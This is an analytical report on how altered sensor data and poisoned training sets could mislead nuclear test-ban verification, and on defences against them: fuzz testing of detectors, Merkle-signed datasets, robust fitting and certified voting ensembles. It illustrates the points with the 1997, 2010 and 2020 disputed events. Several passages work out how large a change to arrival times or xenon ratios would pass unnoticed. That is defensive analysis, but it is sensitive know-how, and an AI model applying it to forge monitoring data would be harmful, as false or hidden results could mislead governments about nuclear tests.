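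Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the University of Wisconsin–Madison planted malicious software in their own detector. Their paper, *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), describes a scenario in which an inspector has to hand a radiation detector to the host state before using it to check a nuclear warhead. The host could then open the detector, defeat its seals and change its software.

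Before handing it over, the inspector measures a harmless radioactive source many times with randomly chosen settings and keeps the list of settings secret. After getting the detector back, the inspector repeats the same sequence and compares each pair of spectra. For a channel with x counts in the first spectrum and y in the second, the program calculates

(x − y)² / (x + y)

and then averages over all channels. If only chance separates the two spectra, the result is around 1. Suppose tampering adds 10% to every channel. With 100 counts per channel, this raises the score by only 10²/210, or about 0.5. With 1,000 counts it raises the score by 100²/2,100, or about 4.8, so detecting small changes requires long measurements or a strong source.

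In the first test, the planted software duplicated 10% of the counts between 2 and 3 pm. A host could use this to remove a tenth of the material from a warhead and still get a normal reading at the scheduled time. The random settings included the detector's clock, which the researchers varied between 1 and 4 pm. Of 100 repeated measurements, 38 exceeded the alarm threshold of 2, compared with none when the detector was clean.

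The second program added or dropped counts to bring the total close to an expected value, and 70 of 100 measurements set off an alarm. The researchers had to raise the threshold to 4, probably because temperature had changed the detector's response. Even at that threshold, the clean detector gave one false alarm, apparently related to start-up.

The first test made things fairly easy for the inspector, since the malicious hour took up a third of the range being searched. If the software were active for one hour a week and the inspector tried 100 random times from the whole week, the chance of missing it every time would be

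(167/168)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 55%.

Malicious software could also activate only when it detects weapons-grade uranium or plutonium. A test with caesium-137, the source used in these experiments, would then never trigger it. Vavrek and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest testing with uranium and plutonium sources, which are harder to handle.

The method also needs a clean baseline, which many detectors already in the field lack. In *Inter-detector differential fuzz testing for tamper detection in gamma spectrometers*, Li, Vavrek and Peisert (2026) tried comparing a suspect detector with a "golden copy", a similar detector that has never left the inspector's laboratory. They used three sodium iodide detectors, two from one manufacturer and one from another. On Sundays, the planted software duplicated each count with a probability of one half.

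Even without tampering, differences between the detectors produced scores of roughly 3 to 15, so no fixed threshold would work. When the researchers plotted the scores against one of the random settings, the untampered measurements formed a curve and the tampered ones lay clearly above it. But they judged this by eye and tested only that one large alteration. Duplicating 10% of the counts, as in the earlier study, would raise the score by only about a twentieth as much, and the scatter around the curve could easily hide that increase.

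These tests suit the IAEA better than the test-ban network because inspectors leave the agency's instruments in locked cabinets and can retrieve them, while a host usually runs its test-ban station all year. The tests also cannot detect whether a host has fed filtered air to an untouched xenon detector.

### Replayed signals in the Purdue reactor

*A One-Class Explainable AI Framework* describes tests with data from a small research reactor at Purdue University in Indiana. The researchers trained a neural network only on data from normal operation. The network uses eight signals, including the positions of the control rods, to predict how many neutrons the detectors will count five seconds later. The software raises an alarm if the prediction error, averaged over 5 or 60 seconds, is too large.

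In the simulated attacks, the reactor kept running at high power while the false data showed it shutting down. The researchers took the false readings from recordings of real shutdowns, so each signal looked natural by itself. They falsified one signal in the first version, two in the second and five in the third.

The software classified about 93% of the seconds in the attack data correctly, and raised false alarms in less than 1% of the seconds in normal operation. It detected only about 81% of the seconds that contained false data, but most of those it missed came at the start, before the false readings began to drop. Once the drop began, it detected the false data every time. However, each version of the attack covered only 26 minutes of data, enough for about eight false shutdowns.

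Simple rules from physics helped to distinguish falsified data from ordinary problems. One rule is that a rod the control system reports as stationary should not change position. In the version with five false signals, the data broke this rule in 94% of the seconds the researchers checked. The rule worked because the attacker had not changed the signals for rod movement. An attacker who replaced all eight signals with a single consistent recording would break none of the rules and would leave the network no real signal to compare with the false ones.

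The researchers also left slow sensor drift for future work and assumed that the attacker knew nothing about the detection software. A host state that studied a published detection method would be harder to catch.

### False alarms across a network

A false-positive rate of 1% sounds low, but the IMS will have 321 monitoring stations. If software checked each one once a day, it would raise

321 × 0.01 ≈ 3.2

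false alarms a day, or about 1,170 a year. Only about one day in 25 would pass without any. The same rate applied to earthquakes would add at least one more a day, since CTBTO typically processes over 100 of them.

If somebody tampered with one station on one day of the year, the software would have an 81% chance of detecting it, but the real alarm would be one of nearly 1,200. The Purdue software is harder to compare because it checks its data every second. A false alarm rate of 1% would amount to more than 14 minutes of false alarms per station per day, though they would probably come in clusters.

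Three alarms a day would not overwhelm an organisation that reviews tens of thousands of events a year. The greater danger is that, after a few hundred alarms caused by maintenance and worn-out parts, analysts may expect the next one to have the same cause. That would help a forger who tampers during maintenance.

Waiting for three alarms in a row would sharply reduce the number of false alarms. If false alarms were independent, the whole network would produce such a run only about once in eight years. Real runs would be more common, because a broken detector usually stays broken until someone repairs it. The rule would also miss any tampering that lasted only a day or two, which may be long enough to hide a passing plume.

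### Protecting the training data

Some false data will get past all these checks, so engineers also need to protect the model. The simplest step is to make sure nobody changes the training set after experts approve it. Dahme's vehicle study, which relabelled trucks as cars, also describes a way to do this. A program computes a hash from each example's name, label and files. It then combines the hashes in pairs, hashing each pair, and repeats this until only one hash, the root, is left. Changing any label changes the root. Dahme signs the root, and the training program stops if the data no longer match it.

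This structure, a Merkle tree, would also let anyone who has the root confirm the label of one event among 760,000 with about 20 further hashes. If the IDC sent the root of every version to the national data centres, an insider could not quietly replace both the data and the root. Engineers could also compare versions to find out when a label changed, and retrain on the last good version. New quantum-resistant signatures are large, which is a problem for station data frames but hardly matters when one signature covers a whole data set.

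A fixed set of reference events can expose some of the damage done by labels that were already false when they were signed. Signing cannot reveal such labels. Engineers choose events whose nature and location they know from other evidence, keep them out of training, and run every new model on them. The National Research Council recommended building up an archive of accurately located events to calibrate stations, not to test models, and suggested using large mine blasts and earthquakes that visibly broke the ground.

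Such a test is more sensitive if engineers compare scores as well as answers. If a refit of NET-VISA lowered the event score for North Korea's February 2013 nuclear test from 821.5 to 500, the program would still report the event, but engineers would have reason to look for altered priors. An attacker who wanted to hide a nuclear test somewhere else could leave this score unchanged, so the reference set needs events from many regions. Nobody seems to have published a test of this defence on a model used for nuclear monitoring.

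Reporting accuracy for each class is another check that takes little effort. Dahme rates it as able to catch relabelled examples, which overall accuracy misses, but not backdoors, because ordinary test data do not contain the trigger. The check also requires correct test labels. If an insider relabels explosions as earthquakes throughout the catalogue, the test set will contain the same false labels, and a model that classifies those explosions as earthquakes will be scored as correct. The labels for this test should therefore also come from the frozen events.

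### Robust fitting

Robust fitting limits how far unusual values can pull a model. Take the simple xenon detector from the beginning, and suppose ten out of every 100 training readings are false and equal to 5.0. The average rises from 0.2 to 0.68 and the standard deviation from 0.1 to about 1.44, so the alarm level becomes

0.68 + 3 × 1.44 ≈ 5.0.

A robust version uses the median instead of the average and measures spread by the typical distance from the median. The same false readings raise its alarm level only from 0.5 to about 0.56.

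This works well for learning what is normal, where a few extreme readings should have little influence. It is riskier for a classifier that has to learn from six explosions among 760,000 events, because a method that ignores data unlike the majority may also ignore the explosions. Engineers could avoid this by fitting each class separately, but six examples give them little basis for deciding which one is the outlier.

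Patient attackers can also keep their false values close to the real ones, so none stands out. Other common defences try to find and remove suspicious examples before training. These often rely on rules of thumb and have failed against attackers who adapted to them, according to *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026).

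### Training many models and taking a vote

Certified methods guarantee that no attacker can change a classification as long as the number of false examples stays below a limit. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training set into k separate parts and trains one model on each. A hash of each example decides which part it goes to, so an attacker cannot move other examples between parts. All k models then vote on how to classify a new event. Adding or removing one example affects only one part, so it can change at most one vote.

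Suppose 50 models vote on an event, and 38 call it an explosion while 12 call it an earthquake. The lead is 26 votes. Each vote that an attacker switches reduces the lead by two, so it takes 13 to produce a tie:

(38 − 12) / 2 = 13.

If the organisation counts ties as explosions, adding or removing up to 13 training examples cannot change the answer. Relabelling an example counts as removing one and adding another, so the guarantee covers only six relabelled examples. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that such votes also protect against backdoors, provided the trigger would not fool models trained on unpoisoned data.

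Using more parts raises the upper limit on the guarantee, which is k/2, but each model then learns from less data and makes more mistakes. Levine and Feizi measured this trade-off on three collections of images. The last column gives how many examples can be added or removed with the vote still guaranteed to be right for half of the test images.

| Images | Parts | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated |
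|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| Animals and vehicles | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| Animals and vehicles | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| German traffic signs | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| German traffic signs | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

Digits are easy to learn, so the method still works with thousands of parts. The traffic signs come in 43 classes, with fewer than 1,000 training images per class on average. Doubling the number of parts for the signs cut the number of changes the method could tolerate from 20 to 4.

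The method fails if the training set contains only six explosions. If engineers divide the set into 50 parts, at least 44 of the models will have no explosions in their training data and will call everything an earthquake, so a real nuclear test will lose by at least 44 votes to 6. The certificate would still guarantee that 18 changes to the training set could not reverse this wrong answer, because it certifies only that an answer is stable, not that it is correct.

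Dividing the data into three parts might give each model two explosions. If all three models then recognised a nuclear test, the guarantee would cover one added or removed example. But a random division leaves at least one part without any explosions about 26% of the time.

The archive of 1,109 recorded explosions would make a vote more practical, because each of 50 models could train on a separate part containing about 22 explosions. But one institution supplied about 41% of the archive's waveforms, and a random division would spread its data over every part. If it had altered them, it could affect all 50 votes. Engineers could instead put all of each contributor's data in a single part. They could then calculate how many dishonest contributors the vote would tolerate, which is closer to the real threat, though only a few contributors may have enough explosions to train a model. Grouping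 the data by host state would work similarly for station tampering.

Defence is easier if only the labels can be false. In a second version of their method, Levine and Feizi let every model learn general features from all the images without labels, and divided only the labels among the parts. With 1,000 parts, this version tolerated 392 false labels on the images of animals and vehicles, with an accuracy of 89%. Seismologists could do something similar, since they have decades of recordings that a network can learn from without labels. This would help against an insider who edits the catalogue, but the guarantee holds only if the recordings are genuine.

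Voting also tolerates more changes to the training data when each model can learn from fewer examples. Wang and colleagues, who proposed the lethal dose conjecture, point out that if it is true, voting among models that need as few examples as possible comes within a constant factor of the best possible defence. By changing only how the models augmented their training images, they doubled the number of tolerated changes for the animals and vehicles and tripled it for the traffic signs, without losing accuracy. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) improves the guarantee by using each example in several models according to a fixed plan. For explosions, the most efficient learner is probably one that starts from physics, such as the ratio of P- to S-waves, and needs examples only to set a threshold.

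The newest work suggests that fewer parts may be enough. The usual certificate assumes that a single false label can switch a model's vote, which is often far too pessimistic. Mohgaonkar and colleagues calculate how many false labels are needed to switch each model. Suppose ten models all vote "explosion" and each would need four false labels to change its vote. The usual certificate covers five false labels, but switching six models would take 24, so the result is safe against 23. In their tests on the animals and vehicles, 10 parts with these calculations tolerated 26.5% more false labels, in the median, than 1,000 parts with the usual certificate.

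A rare class needs fewer parts, but the exact calculation applies to an idealised network of infinite width and, again, covers only false labels. It also cannot make up for a shortage of examples. If an attacker relabels all six explosions, no labelled explosions remain to learn from, so a model that relies on those labels alone can never be safe against more than five changes. Dividing the six explosions equally among three models lowers that limit to three, because relabelling the four explosions in two of the parts is enough to decide the vote.

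## Disputed events: how altered data would change conclusions

Since 1996 governments and scientists have argued several times over whether a small event was a secret nuclear test. The disputes over events in 1997, 2010 and 2020 left a detailed public record. Nobody has shown that anyone tampered with the data in these disputes, but each depended on a few measurements, so they indicate which readings an attacker would have had to change.

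### From bulletin to inspection

The IDC reports events, and states judge whether any of them was a nuclear test. Coxhead and Jepsen (2009), in *Putting the CTBT into practice*, contrast this with IAEA safeguards and the chemical weapons treaty, under which the international body makes the technical assessment itself. Besides the network's data, states may use satellite images and their own intelligence.

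A government with doubts about an event can ask the other state for an explanation. Once the treaty is in force, the government will also be able to request an on-site inspection, which at least 30 of the 51 members of the organisation's Executive Council must approve. Up to 40 inspectors would then have up to 130 days to look for cracks in the ground, test equipment, aftershocks and radioactive gas, and might drill for samples. The treaty's protocol limits the search to one continuous area of 1,000 square kilometres, no more than 50 km across in any direction (Richards, 2000, *Seismology and CTBT Verification*). All member states would receive the report, and the Council could refer the matter to the UN Security Council.

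Coxhead and Jepsen expect votes on inspections to be less political than similar votes under other treaties. Several stations in different countries would normally have recorded the event, so members would argue about its cause rather than whether it happened. That reasoning is weaker if only one station recorded the event or if members distrust the data. A state that wants to block an inspection needs 22 members to vote against it or abstain, and doubt may be enough to produce that many.

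For now the CTBTO can only hold exercises. Africanews reports that 250 experts took part in one in the Namibian desert that ran until 20 November 2026. It was the third large exercise in the organisation's history.

### The Kara Sea, August 1997

Early on 16 August 1997, a tremor of about magnitude 3.5 occurred near Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic islands where the Soviet Union had tested nuclear weapons until 1990. CIA analysts first told senior officials that it was a nuclear explosion, according to RFE/RL, an American-funded broadcaster. The Washington Times published the story 12 days after the event, according to the Federation of American Scientists. American officials then publicly described a seismic event with "explosive characteristics". Russia called it an ordinary earthquake and demanded an apology. Jamestown Foundation's *RUSSIAN NUCLEAR TEST ON NOVAYA ZEMLYA* reports that a Russian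 spokesman linked the media's accusations to the US Senate's debate on ratifying the test ban treaty.

Seismic data had placed the event away from the test site from the first day. Richards and Kim (1997) explain in *Testing the nuclear test-ban treaty* that the prototype IDC located it automatically about an hour afterwards. Under every reasonable model of the Earth's structure, the location was beneath the Kara Sea, where the water is around 400 metres deep. Ringdal et al. (1997), at NORSAR, also placed the event at least 100 km from the test site, though they could not determine its depth.

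The type of event was harder to determine. The nearest monitoring station, the ARCES array in Norway, was out of operation that day, so seismologists turned to KEV, a research station outside the IMS in northern Finland that had recorded a Soviet nuclear test in 1990. Compared with that test, the new event had weaker P-waves relative to its S-waves, as an earthquake should. The gap between the P- and S-wave arrivals was also about eight seconds longer. KEV was 1,127 km from the new event and 1,048 km from the test, so each extra second corresponded to about 10 km of distance. A small aftershock four hours later was further evidence of an earthquake.

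The US government still took more than two months to rule out a nuclear test. Arms Control Association's *CIA Says Seismic Event Near Russian Test Site Not a Nuclear Explosion* (1997) reports that the CIA finally placed the event 130 km from the site, without deciding whether it was an earthquake or some other explosion. The delay was probably due in part to the fact that analysts already believed Russia was carrying out weapons-related experiments on the islands that month, and a weak tremor nearby seemed to fit that belief. The expert panel that reviewed the case agreed that Russia was probably carrying out such experiments.

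Richards and Kim considered the identification straightforward. Ringdal and Kremenetskaya (1999) were less sure that the P- and S-waves justified a confident identification, and noted that small events in the region had been very hard to classify. The location was stronger evidence and would have been harder to falsify. To make the tremor appear to come from the test site, an attacker would have had to shorten the gap at KEV by eight seconds and make matching changes at other stations, some as far away as Kazakhstan. Changing the relative strength of two waves at KEV would have been enough to confuse the classification.

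### North Korea, spring 2010

In the next case, radioactive gas raised the suspicion, and no seismologist had noticed an explosion. In *Radionuclide Evidence for Low-Yield Nuclear Testing in North Korea in April/May 2010*, De Geer (2012) analysed radionuclide traces that four stations in South Korea, Japan and Russia collected in mid-May. A South Korean station near the border measured 10.01 millibecquerels of xenon-135 per cubic metre and 2.45 of xenon-133, a ratio of about 4.1. The ratio there had stayed below 0.55 since 2007, and De Geer gives 0.3 to 0.5 as typical of power reactors.

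A Japanese station on Okinawa detected barium-140. Barium-140 forms from a xenon isotope with a half-life of 13.6 seconds, so the gas must have escaped almost at once, which suggested an explosion. Barium-140 decays into lanthanum-140, so the ratio of the two can be used to estimate when the barium formed. The estimate was 11 May, give or take about a day.

The explanation needed some awkward additions. Another expected xenon isotope was missing, so De Geer proposed that gas from an earlier test had contaminated the chamber. A North Korean newspaper had announced a success with nuclear fusion on 15 April, which supplied a possible date. The South Korean figures came from a member of parliament, and De Geer had to estimate their uncertainty.

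The dating also depended on one correction for how the Okinawa detector counts gamma rays that arrive together. Without it, the earliest possible date would have moved from 10 May to the afternoon of 13 May, after the South Korean station had begun collecting its sample. The two findings would then have been hard to explain by a single test. Someone could cause such an error without altering any measurement, because the correction factor is part of the analysis software.

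Seismologists replied within months. Schaff, Kim and Richards (2012), in *Seismological Constraints on Proposed Low-Yield Nuclear Testing in Particular Regions*, searched the records of MDJ, an open station in northeastern China, for the five days in April and May that De Geer had proposed. Using the waves from North Korea's 2006 and 2009 tests as templates, they looked for similar signals and found none. They concluded that no ordinary underground explosion above about one ton had taken place near the test site on those days, whereas De Geer had assumed that up to 50 tons could have gone unnoticed. Wright (2013), in *Low-Yield Nuclear Testing by North Korea in May 2010*, tested De Geer's idea with models of how the gas would have travelled.

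In 2015, Zhang and Wen reported a tiny tremor near the test site on 12 May 2010, about nine minutes after the period searched by Schaff and colleagues ended. They called it a nuclear explosion of 2.9 tonnes. Kim, Richards and colleagues, in *Evaluation of a Seismic Event, 12 May 2010, in North Korea*, obtained recordings from another network and concluded the opposite. The tremor's P-waves were too weak relative to its S-waves for an explosion, and it probably occurred 4 to 10 km from the 2009 test, whereas Zhang and Wen had put it within 1 km.

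De Geer defended the original claim in 38 North's *The Great 2010 DPRK Nuclear Test Debate* (2015). 38 North's *The Great 2010 DPRK Nuclear Test Debate Continues* (2015) found the satellite images inconclusive. It also pointed out that the tremor came more than seven hours after the first media report of North Korea's announcement, so the announcement could not have referred to it. The National Interest's *Did North Korea Conduct a Secret Nuclear Test in 2010?* judged the test "not proven" and argued that an on-site inspection could have settled the question.

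That verdict seems fair. The seismic evidence makes a test near the known site unlikely, but it does not explain the barium or the xenon.

### Lop Nor, June 2020

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a US under secretary of state, accused China of conducting a nuclear test on 22 June 2020. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, calls this the first direct US accusation that China had broken its obligations as a signatory of the test-ban treaty. Eleven days later another US official, Christopher Yeaw, said a monitoring station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event about 720 km away, at the Lop Nor test site. Reuters' *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (2026) quotes him as seeing "very little possibility" that it was anything but a single explosion. China called the accusation groundless and a pretext for the United States to resume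 testing.

In a more cautious statement issued the same day, CTBTO (2026) reported that its network had detected two very small events 12 seconds apart at 09:18 UTC. Both were far below the size of about 500 tonnes at which the network can identify explosions, so these data alone could not establish the cause. The two approximate positions in the statement are about 59 km apart. A single inspection could not have covered both, because an inspection area can be at most 50 km across.

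JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026) notes that the positions are also well over 100 km from the test site. This does not clear China, because a location from a single station is imprecise. It depends on an estimate of the direction the waves came from, and at 720 km each degree of error moves the event by almost 13 km. NORSAR, which found the signal independently, said it could not determine the exact location.

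NORSAR also found that the P-waves were strong relative to the S-waves, as they would be in an explosion. But Ben Dando, its head of seismology and verification, told NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026) that the signal was weak, came from a single station and could have been natural. NORSAR estimated a size of 3 to 15 tonnes. An American study cited by Liang found that a cavity in hard rock could reduce an explosion's apparent size by a factor of 20 to 40. The signal could therefore have come from a natural event, or from an explosion of anywhere between 3 tonnes, if unmuffled, and 600 tonnes, if muffled by a cavity.

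Other checks did not settle the matter:

- CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, from an American think tank, found nothing conclusive in the images. It also found no event at the site that day in the public earthquake catalogues it searched.
- Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, reprocessed the treaty network's data for 21 to 23 June with a more sensitive method. It found 30 small events in the wider region, 12 of them on 22 June. Most occurred during working hours and were probably mining blasts or other industrial activity, and Kitov did not single out any of them as the alleged test.

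Yeaw's case also depends on reference data. Financial News (2026) reports that Yeaw told diplomats in Geneva that, compared with past explosions and earthquakes, the signal matched a single explosion. But the Kazakh array appears to be the one that Richards described in July 2000 as having opened the month before. If so, it has no recording of a declared Chinese test, because the last was in 1996, and the comparison must rely on recordings from other instruments or other places. Natural earthquakes do happen near the site. *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor Earthquake* (Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk, 2022) describes one of magnitude 4.8 whose waves resembled those of earlier earthquakes more than those of nuclear tests.

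More stations would have helped. PISM (2026), a Polish research institute, notes that the US government complained in a 2020 report about China blocking the CTBTO's access to its seismic sensors. The United States has since tried to improve its reference data. On 30 September 2026 it set off the chemical blast in a tunnel that Trevithick describes, to get better at detecting low-yield nuclear explosions, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026). The experiment may help with future cases, but it cannot provide a second recording from 2020.

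### How far one second moves an event

Waves from a distant event rise steeply, so they sweep across the surface faster than they travel through the rock. This apparent speed is about 13 km per second for an event a little over 3,000 km away and about 24 km per second for one 10,000 km away. Six arrays in northern and central Europe measured speeds of 11 to 18 km per second for a Chinese test in June 1994 (Mykkeltveit et al., 1994).

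Suppose that one distant station alone determines how far away an event is, because the others constrain its position only in other directions. If someone makes that station's arrival time one second wrong, the calculated position moves by roughly 13 to 24 km. A circle of 1,000 square kilometres has a radius of

√(1,000 / π) ≈ 18 km.

If inspectors centred their search on the false position, the larger shift would put the real test site outside it.

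A one-second difference from the predicted arrival time would not look suspicious. Fyen and Ringdal (1993) list arrivals from an earlier Chinese test that, without any tampering, differed from the predicted times by 1.5 to 3.4 seconds. Kitov notes that the IDC accepts differences of up to 2 seconds. A model that had learned a steady one-second offset for the station would even treat the false arrival as the expected one.

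This attack has limited use, however, because with a dozen arrivals most of the error shows up as misfit instead of shifting the estimated location. States could also use satellite images to choose the search area. For small events, unintentional location errors can be much larger than any caused by a one-second change. Even for the 1994 test, with a magnitude of about 5.7, one automatic estimate was about 290 km from the US Geological Survey's catalogue position. A rerun came within about 10 km of it.

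### When an isotope ratio crosses the line

The ratio of xenon-135 to xenon-133 measured in South Korea in 2010 was about eight times the upper end of the range for power reactors, which is 0.5. To bring the ratio down to that level, an attacker would have had to cut the reported xenon-135 from 10.01 to about 1.2 millibecquerels, or raise the xenon-133 to about 20. Either change would be large, but an analyst who saw only the altered figures might not notice it.

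Time makes the attacker's task easier. The ratio falls by a factor of about 5.4 a day, so if the same air had reached the station a day later, it would already have fallen to

4.1 / 5.4 ≈ 0.76.

Reducing the xenon-135 by a third would then have been enough to make the sample look like a reactor release. After two days the ratio would have been 0.14, and the sample would have looked like a reactor release without any tampering.

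To fake a test, an attacker would have to raise a reactor's isotope ratio roughly tenfold and explain why other isotopes did not match. De Geer had this problem with real measurements and needed a second test to explain the missing isotope. Each additional isotope a station measures makes forgery harder, but it can also make a genuine reading harder to interpret.

Poisoning could change a classifier's threshold without altering the reading. If the training data contained false reactor samples with ratios of up to 1, the classifier would label the reading of 0.76 as civilian. Such samples might not look wrong, because some fast reactors do have a ratio near 1, according to De Geer.

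### How weaker evidence changes the odds

The strength of a piece of evidence is how many times more likely it is if the event was an explosion than if it was not. Multiplying it by the prior odds (the odds before anyone looks at the evidence) gives the new odds. Suppose the prior odds of an explosion are 1 to 10,000. This is higher than the base rate in the reviewed bulletins, as might be reasonable near a former test site. Evidence with a strength of 5,000 gives odds of

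5,000 / 10,000 = 0.5,

or 1 to 2, which is a probability of 33%. If tampering cuts the strength to 500, the odds fall to 1 to 20 and the probability to about 5%. A government might well press for an inspection at 33% and file the event away at 5%.

| Prior odds of an explosion | Probability with evidence of 5,000 | Probability with evidence of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 99.98% | 99.8% |
| 1 to 10,000 | 33% | 5% |
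| 1 to 127,000 (base rate in the bulletins) | 4% | 0.4% |

A small change in the waves could weaken the evidence from the classifier that Kim and colleagues built for the 2010 tremor. They trained it on 12 earthquakes and 12 explosions, using the ratio of P- to S-waves at four frequencies. If their statistical assumptions hold, its score is the natural logarithm of the strength of the evidence, so a fall in strength from 5,000 to 500 lowers the score by 2.3. With their published weights, this happens if the P-waves become about 15% weaker relative to the S-waves at all four frequencies.

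The exact figure is uncertain, because 24 events are too few to show how often an earthquake produces a very unusual ratio. But a 15% change is small and would not alter the arrival times, so it would pass any check based on location.

The choice of prior can matter as much as tampering. Kim and colleagues assumed that explosions and earthquakes were equally likely, so any score above zero counted as an explosion. They estimated an error rate of 0.57%. If the prior odds of an explosion were 1 to 10,000, the score would have to exceed 9.2. Explosions score 12.8 on average, with a standard deviation of about 5.1, so around 24% of them would fall below that threshold. Kim and colleagues state their assumption, but a government whose software reported only "earthquake" or "explosion" would not know which prior had produced the result.

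Kim and colleagues also assumed that all 24 labels were correct. One false label would affect a twelfth of a class.

### A missed test, a false accusation and a denial

Missing one small test may have limited military consequences. The study that Liang cites found that tests below 100 tonnes could be useful for safety experiments and simple low-yield devices, while those between 100 tonnes and a kiloton could help improve weapon designs. A state would probably need several tests to gain much, and the network would have another chance to detect testing each time. But if a poisoned model missed the first test because of where it took place, it would probably miss the others too.

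A false accusation could do harm much faster. After De Geer's claim, Richards told State of the Planet (2012), a Columbia University news site, that with a false alarm "you could start a war". A less extreme danger is that other states resume testing. In October 2025 President Trump said that the United States would test "on an equal basis" with other countries, and DiNanno cited this statement just before making the accusation against China. If the 2020 event was natural, a mistaken reading of one station's data could contribute to a real nuclear test.

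General distrust of the network would be slower and perhaps harder to repair. In 1997 critics used the Kara Sea event to argue that nobody could verify the treaty, although the network had correctly located a small tremor within about an hour. Two years later the US Senate voted against ratification. The tremor was only one item in a much larger debate, but the dispute over it shows how people can lose confidence in instruments that worked.

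Distrust would also help a guilty state, which could claim that genuine data were forged. Publicity about poisoned detectors or hacked stations would make that claim easier to believe. Neither Russia nor China made it in the statements quoted above. Russia accepted that there had been a tremor but offered another cause, while China attacked the accusation and its motive.

Its effect depends on how common people think forgery is. Take the evidence with a strength of 5,000 again, and suppose that observers consider a forged record of an explosion just as likely as a secret test, at 1 in 10,000 events. The evidence is then worth only

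1 / (1/5,000 + 1/10,000) ≈ 3,300,

and the probability of a test drops from 33% to 25%. If observers think forgery is ten times as common as testing, it drops to 8%. Nobody has to forge anything to achieve this.

Valid digital signatures would not refute a claim that the station's operator had fed the instruments a false signal. Records from several countries would be stronger evidence against it. A state could hardly persuade others that more than 100 facilities had falsified their records of North Korea's 2017 test, but it could much more easily dismiss a single recording of a magnitude 2.75 event. A state could also avoid such a dispute by withholding its own data, as when Russian stations stopped sending data in 2019.

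### Separate checks that share a weakness

Analyst review, national networks and open seismic data all make it harder for altered data to decide a dispute. Analysts can notice an arrival or wave shape that does not fit, but their review produced no bulletin entry for the events of 09:18 on 22 June 2020. Kitov found only one event in that part of China in the reviewed bulletin for that day, a stronger one 80 minutes later. For the smallest events, the important checks usually begin after an accusation.

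Open data mattered much more in the earlier disputes. KEV and MDJ were both open stations, and Richards and Kim counted more than 10,000 seismic stations worldwide outside the treaty network. Schaff and colleagues also point out that searching one place on a few known days is far more sensitive than monitoring the whole world continuously. An attacker may be able to alter the stations that send data to Vienna, but can hardly predict which university instrument someone will consult five years later.

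These checks are slow, however, and depend on a few people. Richards and Kim took part in the replies in both 1997 and 2010. The checks also depend on access to recordings, and the MDJ station is in China. The recordings that Zhang and Wen used were not openly available, so other researchers had to look for different ones. Such research may become riskier. Novak (2026), in *Američkom seizmologu prijeti smrtna kazna u Kini*, reports that Youlin Chen, an American seismologist, is accused of espionage in China and could face the death penalty.

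In their study of the 2010 tremor, Kim and colleagues found matching signals at five stations. They multiplied the chances of a false match at each station and got about 1 in 77 billion. This calculation assumes that false matches at different stations are independent. That is reasonable for random noise, which differs from station to station, but a forger with access to the archive of a network that ran several of the stations could create false matches at those stations together.

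Shared training data create the same problem among organisations. Suppose that three national centres each run a detector that misses a certain kind of altered record 20% of the time. If their failures are independent, all three miss it in

0.2³ = 0.8%

of cases. If all three trained on the same poisoned data and fail on the same records, the figure is 20%. Even partial overlap removes most of the benefit. If half of each detector's failures come from a flaw that all three share, they fail together about 10% of the time, or more than 12 times as often as independent detectors would.

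Overlap in training data may be hard to see. Three centres could use different programs, written by different teams, but still take their labels from the IDC's bulletins, their explosion records from the same archive and their simulated xenon samples from the same code. People would still make the final judgement, as the IAEA requires for safeguards conclusions, but they might take agreement between the three results as confirmation.

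A national centre could reduce the overlap by keeping a set of events it has labelled from its own recordings, and by using at least one method that needs no training data, such as comparing arrival times by hand. It could also tell its government which data each result depends on. In a dispute over a small event, two results from separate data would be stronger evidence than ten from the same source.
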